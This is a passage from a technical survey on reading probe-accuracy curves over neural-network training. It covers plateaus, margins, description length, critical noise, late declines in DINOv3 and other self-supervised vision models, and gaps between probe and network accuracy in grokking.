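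With natural data, researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling by training a strong model on the full input. If that model falls short of the true ceiling, the estimate is too low and the activations look better than they are.

OpenCoder gives an example of a flat curve that correctly indicates that learning has finished. At one point in a `for` loop, the grammar allows several continuations, and the test prompts were generated using known frequencies for them. The entropy of those frequencies was 0.571 nats, the lowest average loss possible for a predictor that knows only the frequencies. Wilam found that the model's loss was close to that value, at 0.55 to 0.59.

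The compositional moral curve is harder to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that its plateau near 0.77 could reflect the limits of either the 1-billion-parameter model or a linear probe on activations averaged over the sentence. But 0.77 is also an average over all 16 layers. At the end of pretraining, a linear probe on layer 7 alone reached 0.858 on these pairs, so neither the labels nor linear probes limit accuracy to 0.77. That score comes from a later checkpoint, a different split of the data and the best of 16 layers, so it doesn't show how far individual layers exceeded the average at step 36,000.

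He proposes repeating the test on larger models, reasoning that a higher score would show that the model was the bottleneck. But larger models also have more activations per layer, which gives a linear probe more inputs. Training the probes on more labelled pairs would be a simpler check. They had only 320 training sentences, far fewer than the activations in a layer, so a shortage of labels could have limited their accuracy.

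Another check is to widen the probe's hidden layer, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did with real and shuffled labels. If the extra width helps significantly more with the real labels, the activations hold information that the smaller probe missed. A linear probe can miss information even when the encoding is linear. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that this can happen under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

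### Harder contrasts and margins

A harder dataset is the most direct remedy for a plateau near 100% because it leaves the curve room to rise, but it doesn't always work. Wilam trained probes to distinguish two grammatical roles of one word, such as `for` in a loop and `for` in a list comprehension. The probes scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the untrained model, but their median score was 0.999 from the first trained checkpoint onwards. The preceding tokens probably make this contrast easy, since a comprehension has an opening bracket and an expression before the word. A harder dataset also measures a different property, so it can't show what happened to the original one after its curve flattened.

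Measuring the margin keeps the original dataset. For an example with label $y_i = \pm 1$, the margin is its signed distance from the probe's boundary:

$$m_i = \frac{y_i\,(w\cdot h_i + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

In the Gaussian example the average margin is $d/2$, so it doubles from 2 to 4 while accuracy rises by barely two points.

In image classifiers, classes can keep separating after training accuracy has reached its maximum. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training three kinds of network on seven datasets after they classified nearly all training pictures correctly. The last-layer activations of each class kept contracting towards the class average, and the class averages moved towards equal distances from one another. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*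 (2023) describes a margin that grows gradually throughout this phase. Papyan and colleagues found that the networks also became more accurate on new pictures and harder to fool with small, deliberate alterations, so the extra separation coincided with useful learning. They measured the contraction on training pictures, for the classes the networks were learning to recognise, so a probe for some other property may not behave the same way.

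In OpenCoder, the margin changed while accuracy stayed flat. The median margin rose from 13.8 at the first trained checkpoint to 16.5 after 84 billion tokens, then fell to 14.8 by the end. Margins rose over the first interval for 128 of 164 constructs and fell over the second for 149. But margins depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation doubles every distance without changing how much the classes overlap. Wilam's margins are also in each probe's own units, so changes in the fitted weights can affect them. Dividing the difference between the classes' average scores by the spread of scores within a class removes the effect of scale. In the Gaussian example, this ratio is $d$.

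### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort, and description length is a way to count that effort in bits. Voita and Titov, who proposed it for probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, give two ways to calculate it. The online code adds up the losses of a probe that trains on a growing part of the data. With $K$ classes and blocks of examples $B_1, \dots, B_S$, its length is

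$$L_{\text{online}} = \lvert B_1\rvert \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{i\in B_s}\log_2\frac{1}{p_s(y_i\mid h_i)},$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_s$ gives to the right label. The first term treats all classes as equally likely, because there is no trained probe yet. The variational code instead adds the cost of describing the probe to the cost of the labels:

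$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P) + \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{i}\log_2\frac{1}{p_w(y_i\mid h_i)}\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution over probe weights $w$ that we fix before training, $Q$ is the distribution after training, and the KL term measures how far $Q$ is from $P$.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, using a probe with two large hidden layers. Their results with the online code were:

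| ELMo layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Part-of-speech code (kilobits) | Control code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe did better on the arbitrary labels than on the real ones, but the code for the arbitrary labels was much longer. Layers 1 and 2 differ by 0.2 points of accuracy, and changing the random seed was enough to reverse their order. Their code lengths differ by about a fifth, and their order was the same for all five seeds. The variational code ranked the layers the same way. These comparisons are between layers of a finished model, but the same problem arises when two checkpoints have nearly equal accuracies.

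In the Gaussian example, an ideal probe needs about 0.51 bits per label at $d=2$, 0.09 at $d=4$ and 0.0001 at $d=8$. Description length therefore still falls when $d$ doubles from 4 to 8, and it also falls if the probe needs fewer examples to find the boundary. But it has a floor too, because once the labels need almost no bits, only the bits needed to learn the boundary can fall.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that the ranking can depend on the size of the labelled set. ELMo's word vectors had the shortest part-of-speech code with 461 labels, but layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838. At the smaller size no layer supported good predictions, so any ranking was premature. They propose fixing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and counting the labels a probe needs to reach it. For a loss of 0.1, layer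 1 needed about 238,000 labels and layer 2 about 475,000, while the word vectors did not reach the target even with all the available labels. If there are too few labels, this method gives only a lower bound rather than a false ranking. If it were applied to checkpoints, the count could keep falling after accuracy on the full labelled set had flattened.

A more sensitive measure of one property can't detect the learning of another. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa models trained on 1 million to about 30 billion words. On ten tasks, most of them linguistic, average probe scores had made 90% of their gain by 20 million words. Most of the drop in description length also came before 100 million words. Yet fine-tuned performance on most of the language-understanding tasks improved fastest above 1 billion words and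 was still rising at 30 billion. The models came from separate training runs, so the results don't track a single run, but they suggest that a plateau in both measures can mean that the model has largely finished learning the probed properties and is now learning something else.

### Critical noise

Another way to look past the plateau is to make the probe's task harder by disturbing the activations. Reblitz-Richardson trains a probe on clean activations, adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each test activation, and looks for the smallest noise level in a list $S$ that brings accuracy below 0.6:

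$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma \in S : \mathrm{Acc}(h+\varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

He calls encodings with a low critical noise $\sigma^*$ fragile. In the Gaussian example, noise widens each cloud to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, and accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

Setting this to 0.6 gives the exact critical noise. The last two columns of the table show what the method would report if it tried only the levels 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, as in the original experiments, or also 30 and 100, as in the later ones:

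| Distance $d$ | Accuracy without noise (%) | Exact critical noise | Five noise levels | Seven noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1 | 3.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 97.7 | 7.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 99.997 | 15.8 | 10 (the maximum) | 30 |

The exact critical noise doubles when $d$ goes from 4 to 8, so it can show a change that accuracy doesn't. Measuring it with a coarse list of noise levels can hide that change. With five levels, every distance above about 1.6 gets the value 10, so some probes with a clean accuracy of only 79% already get the highest possible robustness score.

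Critical noise also can't show why an encoding is robust. An encoding can have $d=4$ because one activation has class averages 4 apart, or because sixteen independent activations each have class averages 1 apart, and the critical noise is the same in both cases.

The accuracy of the moral-word probes for OLMo 2 stayed near 0.95 at steps 4,000, 10,000 and 36,000, while mean critical noise, measured with seven noise levels, was 18.3, 18.4 and 4.7. Late layers tolerated much more noise than early ones, seven times as much at the last checkpoint.

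Most of this pattern came from the scale of the activations. If all activations become eight times as large, the classes overlap as much as before, but disturbing them takes eight times as much noise. In OLMo 2, the typical size of an activation grew about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same size and retrained the probes, late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, critical noise no longer increased steadily with depth. The change over time also nearly disappeared, with a mean of 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

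He still recommends unscaled values for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer. His own results are evidence against this, because rescaling removed the decline over time, which would be unlikely if the layers had kept their scale during training. The rescaled curve provides little evidence that the moral-word encoding changed after step 4,000, although the gaps between noise levels could hide slow growth.

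For a linear probe, there is no need for a list of levels or for random noise. The expected accuracy under noise follows directly from the margins of the $n$ test examples:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

Critical noise is then a summary of the margins, and it needs the same correction for scale.

The best evidence for critical noise comes from Reblitz-Richardson's recheck of a fine-tuning experiment, which used an exact calculation of this kind. He had fine-tuned the checkpoint from step 1,000 on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in all three cases. After rescaling, critical noise was 1.37 for the model trained on repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% interval for the difference between the models trained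 on repeated statements and on stories ran from 0.01 to 0.91. So critical noise probably revealed a difference that accuracy missed, but the interval barely excludes zero, and the experiment needs repeating with other random seeds.

### Profiles of individual neurons

Wilam's calibrated concept profile involves no trained probe. It gives each of OpenCoder's 147,456 neurons a number for how strongly the neuron responds to a construct. Set $A$ contains prompts with the construct in its role, and set $B$ contains prompts with the same word outside that role. The activation $x_j$ of neuron $j$ is first expressed relative to the neuron's mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ on ordinary code at the same kind of position. The entry for the neuron is the difference between the two averages:

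$$z_j = \frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad p_j = \operatorname{mean}_{A}(z_j) - \operatorname{mean}_{B}(z_j).$$

Wilam generated the prompts twice, with the same basic structures but different surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is the unit of noise. Between the first two trained checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, the typical profile moved by 8.56 units. It was still moving by 3.56 units per 1,000 steps at around 84 billion tokens, although probe accuracy had been flat throughout.

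Standardising responses can also mislead about their size. Over training, the standardised profile grew for 144 of 169 constructs, while the response in raw units shrank for 148. The standardised profile grew because the neurons' ordinary variation had shrunk, which made the same response look larger. Wilam therefore measures size in raw units and uses the standardised profile to identify which neurons respond.

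Profiles can also mislead in the opposite direction from accuracy, by continuing to change after the model has stopped improving. From 84 billion tokens to the end of training, the loss at the grammar-restricted positions was flat in 20 of 24 series and fell in none. But for all 169 constructs, the set of the 5% most responsive neurons was still changing at the last checkpoint. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that the overall geometry of activations in OLMo 2 and Pythia passes through distinct phases while the loss falls almost steadily.

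Removing the responsive neurons is a better test of whether the changes affect the model's performance. For the 16 constructs where this was possible, Wilam compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from removing equally many random neurons. The median difference was 0.06 nats at the first checkpoint, 0.25 after 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end, so the model seems to have grown more dependent on whichever neurons responded at the time. When Wilam removed the neurons identified at 84 billion tokens from the final model, the difference was 0.14 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.42. The model's reliance had probably shifted largely to other neurons, although a newly fitted probe read the constructs almost perfectly at both checkpoints.

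## When probe accuracy falls late in training

When probe accuracy falls late in training, the network may have lost useful information, another layer may now contain it, or the probe may have become worse at reading it. The best-documented falls occur in self-supervised image networks, where one probe's score declines for most of the run while another's keeps rising.

### Segmentation gets worse while classification improves

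*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case, in a vision transformer of the same name with 6.7 billion parameters. The network cuts a picture into square patches and computes an activation vector for each patch and for the class token, an extra position that summarises the whole picture. One part of the training loss applies to the class token and another to the patches.

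They trained two kinds of linear probe on the checkpoints. One predicted a picture's ImageNet class from the class token. The other predicted from each patch vector what the patch shows, which produces a map of the objects in the picture, called a segmentation. The usual score for such a map is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, it counts the pixels that the probe assigns to the class correctly (TP), assigns to it wrongly (FP) and misses (FN):

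$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

and mIoU is the average over classes.

ImageNet accuracy rose throughout the million-step run. Segmentation on VOC, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects, got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Segmentation also got worse from around the same step in a network with about a billion parameters, though less severely. The larger network's learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so a change in the learning rate can't explain its decline in segmentation.

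At step 200,000, a patch vector had a high cosine similarity mostly with the vectors of related patches nearby. By step 600,000, it was also similar to the vectors of many irrelevant patches, and the patch vectors had become more similar to the class token. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that the patch vectors had become less local and that the image-level part of the loss had come to dominate.

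A simplified model shows why this could hurt segmentation. Suppose that each patch vector is the sum of a part $g$, common to the whole picture, and a local part $l_r$. If the local parts all have the same length and are perpendicular to $g$ and to one another, the cosine between any two patches is

$$\cos(h_r, h_s) = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert l\rVert^2}.$$

When this cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the local part shrinks from 80% to 20% of the vector's squared length. A linear probe can still ignore $g$ if $g$ lies in directions where the local parts have no component. Otherwise, differences in $g$ between images add noise for a probe that has to tell patches apart.

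### Repair by Gram anchoring

Siméoni and colleagues repaired the patch vectors by adding a loss that ties their similarities to those of an earlier checkpoint. Let the rows of $X_S$ be the patch vectors of one picture in the current network, scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ hold the same vectors from the earlier checkpoint, the anchor. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \big\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \big\rVert_F^2.$$

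Each product is a Gram matrix, a table of the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches. The loss adds up the squared differences between the two tables. Applying the same rotation $R$ to all the current vectors leaves their table unchanged, because $(X_S R)(X_S R)^\top = X_S X_S^\top$. The network can therefore keep changing its activations as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

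They applied this loss only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The best results came from showing the anchor each picture at twice the normal resolution and shrinking its output to match. These are the scores with different anchors:

| Anchor | Resolution for the anchor | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation on ADE20k (mIoU) | Depth error on NYU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
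| None | | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000 | Normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000 | Double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000 | Double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

An anchor from step 1,000,000 worked less well, because its patch similarities had already deteriorated. The anchor supplied the local information again during the repair, so the quick recovery doesn't show that the late checkpoint still contained it.

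Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) used the same method for *HERO*, a network for microscope images of tissue. They trained it for 450,000 steps, then continued for 20,000 steps with the Gram loss. They took the anchor from step 200,000, before the patch vectors had begun to degrade. Choosing such an anchor requires measuring the quality of the patch vectors during training. If they had chosen by image-level accuracy, they would have picked the latest checkpoint, which makes a poor anchor.

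### Two sound probes, opposite rankings

If ImageNet accuracy rises at every checkpoint after step 200,000 and the segmentation score falls at every one, the rank correlation between the two probe scores over that period is −1. This can happen even when both probes are well fitted, because they use different activations and predict different properties. No single checkpoint is then best for both tasks. A developer who needs a classifier should keep the last checkpoint, and one who needs segmentation should keep one from around step 200,000 or repair a later one.

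Segmentation is a coarse summary of what the patch vectors contain. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured two finer properties, appearance and correspondence. For appearance, they fitted linear probes that predict a patch's colours, edges and textures from its vector. For correspondence, they tested whether patches from a cropped picture matched the right region of the original. They trained pairs of networks in four sizes, with one network in each pair using DINOv3's patch-level loss and the other trained without it.

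The patch-level loss improved segmentation at every network size, but its effect on the two finer properties, correspondence and appearance, depended on size. In the two smaller sizes, correspondence became much worse while appearance stayed about as readable. In the two larger sizes, correspondence held up or improved, but all six measures of appearance fell at the last layer. Gram anchoring didn't reliably improve both properties together either. These networks differ in their training loss, so the results can't show when a decline starts, but they show that segmentation scores can rise even as local detail is lost.

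### Sixteen methods with a late decline

DINOv3 is unusually large and its training loss is unusually complex, but probe accuracy can fall without either condition. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller networks with sixteen self-supervised methods, most of them for 800 epochs on ImageNet. They measured segmentation accuracy with probes every ten epochs on four datasets, and report that an earlier checkpoint scored higher than the last one for every method.

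Part of that result would be expected even if nothing had declined, because the best of 80 noisy scores will nearly always be higher than the last. For methods such as SimSiam and VICReg, the gaps are only a few tenths of a point and may be noise. Other gaps are far too large to be noise. On VOC, a network trained with MoCo v3 scored 42.0 at an intermediate checkpoint and 5.9 at the end, and one trained with DINO, an ancestor of DINOv3, fell from 56.3 to 45.8.

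The segmentation scores can't have fallen because the networks became too specialised to ImageNet, whose pictures differ from those in the segmentation tests. When Dai and colleagues trained DINO on COCO, one of the segmentation datasets, and evaluated it on the same dataset, the score still fell from 36.3 to 32.3, about as much as after training on ImageNet.

The decline also appears without linear probes and on tasks other than segmentation. When Dai and colleagues allowed the networks' own weights to change during segmentation training, the last checkpoint was still worse than the best by an average of 2.9 points across ten methods and three datasets, or 1.1 points without MoCo v3. Performance also declined on depth estimation and on video object tracking, which needs no trained probe because it matches patches directly. The tracking score of MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden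 patches, dropped from 49.2 to 41.2.

### Estimating segmentation quality without labels

Dai and colleagues propose a score called DSE (dense representation structure estimator) for choosing a checkpoint when there are no segmentation labels. It groups the patch vectors of 2,048 training pictures into clusters, which stand in for classes, and combines three quantities:

$$\mathrm{DSE} = M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}} + \lambda M_{\text{dim}}.$$

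$M_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance from a patch vector to the nearest centre of another cluster, and $M_{\text{intra}}$ measures the size of the clusters:

$$M_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i(Z_j)}{\sqrt{N_j - 1}},$$

where $Z_j$ contains the $N_j$ vectors of cluster $j$ after subtracting their mean, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ describe its spread in each direction. $M_{\text{dim}}$ is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the patch vectors fill. The weight $\lambda$ gives $M_{\text{dim}}$ the same spread over the checkpoints as $M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}}$.

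Measuring whole clusters is more informative than checking whether each vector is closer to its own cluster's centre than to any other. That check is simpler, but the estimated accuracy would always be 100% because the clustering method, k-means, assigns every vector to the nearest centre.

The components of DSE also suggest two different causes of decline. In MoCo v3, the patch vectors collapsed into fewer directions. In DINO, the clusters began to overlap more around epoch 300 because they were shrinking more slowly than the distances between them. Dai and colleagues supported this diagnosis by adding each component to the training loss separately. Rewarding more dimensions raised MoCo v3's VOC score from 49.1 to 52.3, while rewarding separation alone made training collapse. For DINO, rewarding separation helped more than rewarding dimensions (0.8 points compared with 0.3), but these gains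 are small and have no error bars.

DSE is useful for ranking checkpoints, but its reliability varies. Dai and colleagues measured how well its rankings agreed with segmentation scores using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of checkpoint pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ was 0.57, which means DSE ordered about 78% of pairs correctly. The value reached about 0.9 for SwAV, a clustering method, but was 0.00 for DINO on COCO, no better than chance.

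Choosing a checkpoint requires only that the top of the ranking be good. For DINO on COCO, selecting by DSE still gained 4.1 points over the last checkpoint. The average gain over all methods and datasets was 3.0 points, close to the 3.6 from selecting with labels. But the average is a poor forecast for any one method, because MoCo v3 gained 18.5 points while nine of the sixteen methods gained less than one. Without MoCo v3, the average is 2.0. This version of the score is available only after the run, since $\lambda$ depends on the spread over all saved checkpoints.

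### Small language models that get worse

Late declines also occur in language models, during both reinforcement learning and pretraining. A refit probe lost accuracy on OLMo 3 during reinforcement learning. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) examines Pythia models whose own performance fell late in pretraining. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss rose again towards the end, even on text drawn from the training data. The 160-million-parameter model answered 79.6% of a set of science questions correctly at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last.

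Their explanation starts with the limited rank of a linear readout. With $d$ activations per token, the table of scores it gives to all words in all contexts has rank at most $d$, but the true word probabilities seem to require a much higher rank. To measure the effect, they froze larger models and trained new readouts of limited rank on the last activations. These readouts are in effect linear probes for the next token. Predictions got noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size.

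In the smallest models, the last layer changed abruptly at about the same time as the loss rose. Anisotropy, measured as the average cosine similarity between activation vectors, jumped, and one singular value of the readout became much larger than the rest. But the loss of the 410-million-parameter model rose without this jump in anisotropy.

Activations can become more similar without losing information. If a layer's vectors are equally long and perpendicular to one another, and training adds to each of them the same perpendicular vector, three times as long, their average cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9. A linear probe can cancel the added vector by changing its bias. To find out whether the encoder or the readout is at fault, researchers could train a new full-rank readout on frozen activations from the best checkpoint and another on those from the last. If both reach the same loss,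 the encoder has kept the information the readout needs, and the original readout is using it badly.

### What a classifier discards

A network can also improve at its own task by discarding information about others. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained ResNet-50 to classify ImageNet pictures with nine different losses, then fitted linear probes for eight other datasets. They measured how tightly the last activations cluster by ImageNet class with

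$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between pictures of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all pictures. The rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy on the other datasets was −0.93.

One of the losses has a temperature setting that controls the separation:

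| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Probe for car models (%) | Probe for pet breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 | 91.7 |
| 0.03 | 77.5 | 0.475 | 51.8 | 92.3 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 0.634 | 38.6 | 91.0 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 | 89.3 |

ImageNet accuracy is unchanged between the last two rows, but the car probe's accuracy falls by 13 points. This is probably because ImageNet has few car categories, so pulling each category's activations together removes the differences between car models. The pet probe's accuracy hardly falls, because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

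This comparison is between separate networks, and whether the same trade-off appears within one run would depend on the loss. With ordinary cross-entropy, class separation on the training images peaked at epoch 32 and then fell. With the other losses, it was highest at the last checkpoint, so those runs are more likely to show a late decline in probe accuracy.

### Diagnosing a decline

The checks below apply when the researcher has fitted a new probe at each checkpoint by the same procedure and the fall in accuracy is larger than the noise.

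| Possible explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The scale or conditioning of the activations changed | Normalise or whiten the activations at each checkpoint and choose the penalty again | The linear probe recovers |
| The property moved | Probe every layer and several token or patch positions | The score holds or rises somewhere else |
| The encoding became nonlinear | Fit a small nonlinear probe and run a control task | The nonlinear probe recovers, and the control score doesn't rise with it |
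| The information is gone | Run all of the checks above, with more labels | Every score falls |

Checking the scale of the activations should come first because it takes little computation and scale can have a large effect. In DINOv3, a few activations grew very large over training while keeping nearly the same value across patches and images. Removing them at test time hardly changed performance, so they carried little information, but they can make a probe harder to fit. Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying the network's final normalisation layer before probing the last layer, and batch normalisation before probing earlier layers.

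Normalising each activation separately may not be enough, because a property can lie along a combination of activations that varies very little. Ridge regression, which adds the weight penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors, shows the effect exactly. Along a principal direction of the activations with variance $v$, it multiplies the ordinary regression weight by

$$s = \frac{nv}{nv+\lambda}$$

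for $n$ training examples. Suppose that the label is an exact linear function of this direction. If $nv = 9\lambda$, then $s = 0.9$ and the probe's $R^2$ is $1-(1-s)^2 = 0.99$. If training shrinks the variance to a ninth, $s$ falls to 0.5 and $R^2$ to 0.75, although the direction still determines the label exactly. Whitening gives all directions the same variance and would undo this fall. It also amplifies directions that contain only noise, so it needs enough examples.

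A search over layers has to cover the late checkpoint too. In the finished DINOv3 network, ImageNet accuracy and segmentation improve steadily from layer to layer, but depth estimation and tracking are best at around layer 32 of 40. A curve from the last layer alone would understate how well a probe can read geometry. Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger networks. The patch-level loss made some appearance measures slightly easier to read in shallow or middle layers, while all of them became harder to read at the end.

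Kakati came closest to running the full set of checks, on 13 of the runs in which factors of the synthetic images abruptly became harder to read. One check was canonical correlation analysis, the second step of Saphra and Lopez's similarity measure, whose result is unchanged by any invertible linear map of the activations. Two combinations of the three factors kept correlations above 0.98 with the activations, but the correlation of the third combination fell, which rules out rotation and rescaling as explanations. Probes at individual patch positions, and on all positions together, showed the same drop. Two kinds of nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one at the final checkpoint in 12 of the 13 runs, and new test images changed the scores by less than 0.02.

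All of these probes read the encoder's output, so an earlier layer could still hold the missing combination. But the checks leave few other explanations. Each encoder had mainly lost one combination involving all three factors, so the decline in all three probes didn't reflect a general deterioration. The combination was almost exactly the same in 55 of the 56 declines across all of Kakati's runs. Probe accuracy never declined for a masked autoencoder trained on the same images, so neither the images nor the probe caused the declines.

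### When a decline does no harm

A decline in probe accuracy is harmless if the task no longer requires the property, or if later training will restore it. Whether the task requires the property depends on how people will use the network. The car probe's fall from 62.9% to 25.7% doesn't matter to someone who needs only the ImageNet classes, but it is a serious loss for someone who wants to recognise car models from frozen activations.

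Fine-tuning can close a large gap in probe accuracy but leave a smaller one nearly unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and with the temperature-controlled loss. On car models, both reached 91.3%, although their linear probes had scored 60.3% and 36.7%. On scene recognition, the probes had scored 62.0% and 55.0%, and the gap after fine-tuning was still 6.5 points. Before dismissing a decline, researchers should fine-tune both the peak checkpoint and the last one on the task itself. When Dai and colleagues did this for segmentation with iBOT, a self-supervised method that trains on patches as well as whole pictures, the last checkpoint was still two points worse on COCO than the best.

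## When the probe finds what the model does not use

A probe can be right where the network is wrong, because it replaces the network's own readout. The network computes $f(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(x)$, while a probe on the last activations depends only on the encoder $\phi$. Training changes both the encoder and the readout, and one can improve while the other stays the same or gets worse.

### How the two curves separate

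Take again two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and centres a distance $d$ apart, which the best probe separates with an accuracy of $\Phi(d/2)$. Suppose that the readout's boundary passes through the midpoint but is tilted, so that its weight vector makes an angle $\theta$ with the line between the centres. The network's accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{network}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\cos\theta\right).$$

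Three checkpoints of an imaginary run show both ways in which the curves can separate:

| Checkpoint | Distance $d$ | $\cos\theta$ | Probe (%) | Network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 84.1 | 69.1 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 97.7 | 69.1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

From A to B, the encoder moves the classes apart while the readout turns away from the best direction, so probe accuracy rises without any improvement in the network's answers. From B to C, only the readout $W_{\text{out}}$ changes, and the network's accuracy rises by almost 29 points while the probe curve stays flat.

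### Grokking

Chou and colleagues tracked the encoder and the readout separately in networks that grok. They trained a simple feedforward network and a small transformer on each of three tasks: adding two numbers modulo 113, composing two permutations of five items, and computing the parity of three bits hidden among 40.

For the encoder they used the critical dimension, which measures how easily the classes can be separated after a random projection. Let $p(n)$ be the probability that a flat boundary still separates two classes when the $N$ activations are projected at random onto $n$ dimensions. The critical dimension is

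$$N_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(1-p(n)\big),$$

and a lower value means that fewer dimensions are enough. It can change while probe accuracy doesn't. If two clouds spread out in a direction that has nothing to do with the class, the best linear probe ignores the spread, but more of the random projections mix the classes. Unlike the progress measures that other researchers designed for particular grokking tasks, it needs only the class labels.

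According to an earlier theory, a grokking network first fits the training data with its readout while its features stay almost fixed, and starts learning features later. Taken strictly, this means the critical dimension should not fall until the network begins to generalise. Chou and colleagues counted generalisation as starting when test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum or, for parity, when it reached 60% accuracy. By then the critical dimension had already made roughly 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples and 5% to 50% on test examples.

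The test figures are better evidence than the training figures, because memorising can also separate the training examples. They contradict the strict reading, but at the low end of the range nearly all the improvement on new examples came after onset. The parity transformer also grokked in only one of three runs.

Chou and colleagues argue that the readout meanwhile favours the training examples. They measured how well the similarities between activations match the labels, which under idealised assumptions determines how fast a new readout would start to learn. The match was better on training examples than on test examples, and the gap was usually largest between perfect training accuracy and the onset of generalisation. But this measure doesn't involve $W_{\text{out}}$, so it shows that the activations made the training examples easier to fit, but not how the actual readout used those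 activations.

### Delayed generalisation that comes from the training recipe

Comparing the probe with the network's output tests the readout more directly. Chou and colleagues list four warning signs, two or three of which appeared in each of two image-classification cases:

| Warning sign | Evidence | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The readout overfits | The gap between training and test accuracy is much larger for the network than for the probe | Handwritten digits |
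| The activations get worse | Probe accuracy falls while the critical dimension rises | Handwritten digits; in weaker form with label noise |
| The readout is suboptimal | The probe is much more accurate than the network | Label noise |
| The activations follow a false signal | They match wrong labels better than right ones | Label noise |

The first case is a published example of grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It multiplies the initial weights by six and trains on only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Before test accuracy began its late rise, probe accuracy had been falling and the critical dimension rising. So the encoder was getting worse during the period when, in real grokking, it slowly improves. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and the warning signs disappeared. Both settings changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered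 more.

The second case is epoch-wise double descent in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with up to a fifth of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. While test accuracy fell, probe accuracy on the correct labels levelled off above the network's accuracy, so a probe curve would have missed most of the decline. As test accuracy recovered, the activations matched the wrong labels better than the correct ones. Training without label noise produced none of these effects.

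A probe can outperform the network for reasons other than the readout failing to use information. Chou and colleagues fitted their probes with a strong penalty on the weights, whereas the ResNet had none. A probe trained on corrected labels also has better data than a readout trained on the wrong ones, and would probably do better even on equally good activations.

### Right probes on wrong answers

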